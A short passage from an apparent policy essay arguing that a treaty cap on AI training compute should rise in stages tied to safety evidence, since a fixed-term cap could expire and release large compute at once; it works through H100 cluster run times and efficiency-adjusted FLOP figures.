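A fixed term would be especially risky with this kind of cap. If a 10²⁴ FLOP limit expired after five years, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within twelve days. If efficiency had tripled every year, that run would be equivalent to one of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the treaty began. Raising the cap in stages, as Finke suggests, would give governments time to test each generation of models before allowing the next. If the treaty renewed automatically and the first increase required evidence that the models were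 safe, a president could not release all that computing power at once by letting a deadline pass.
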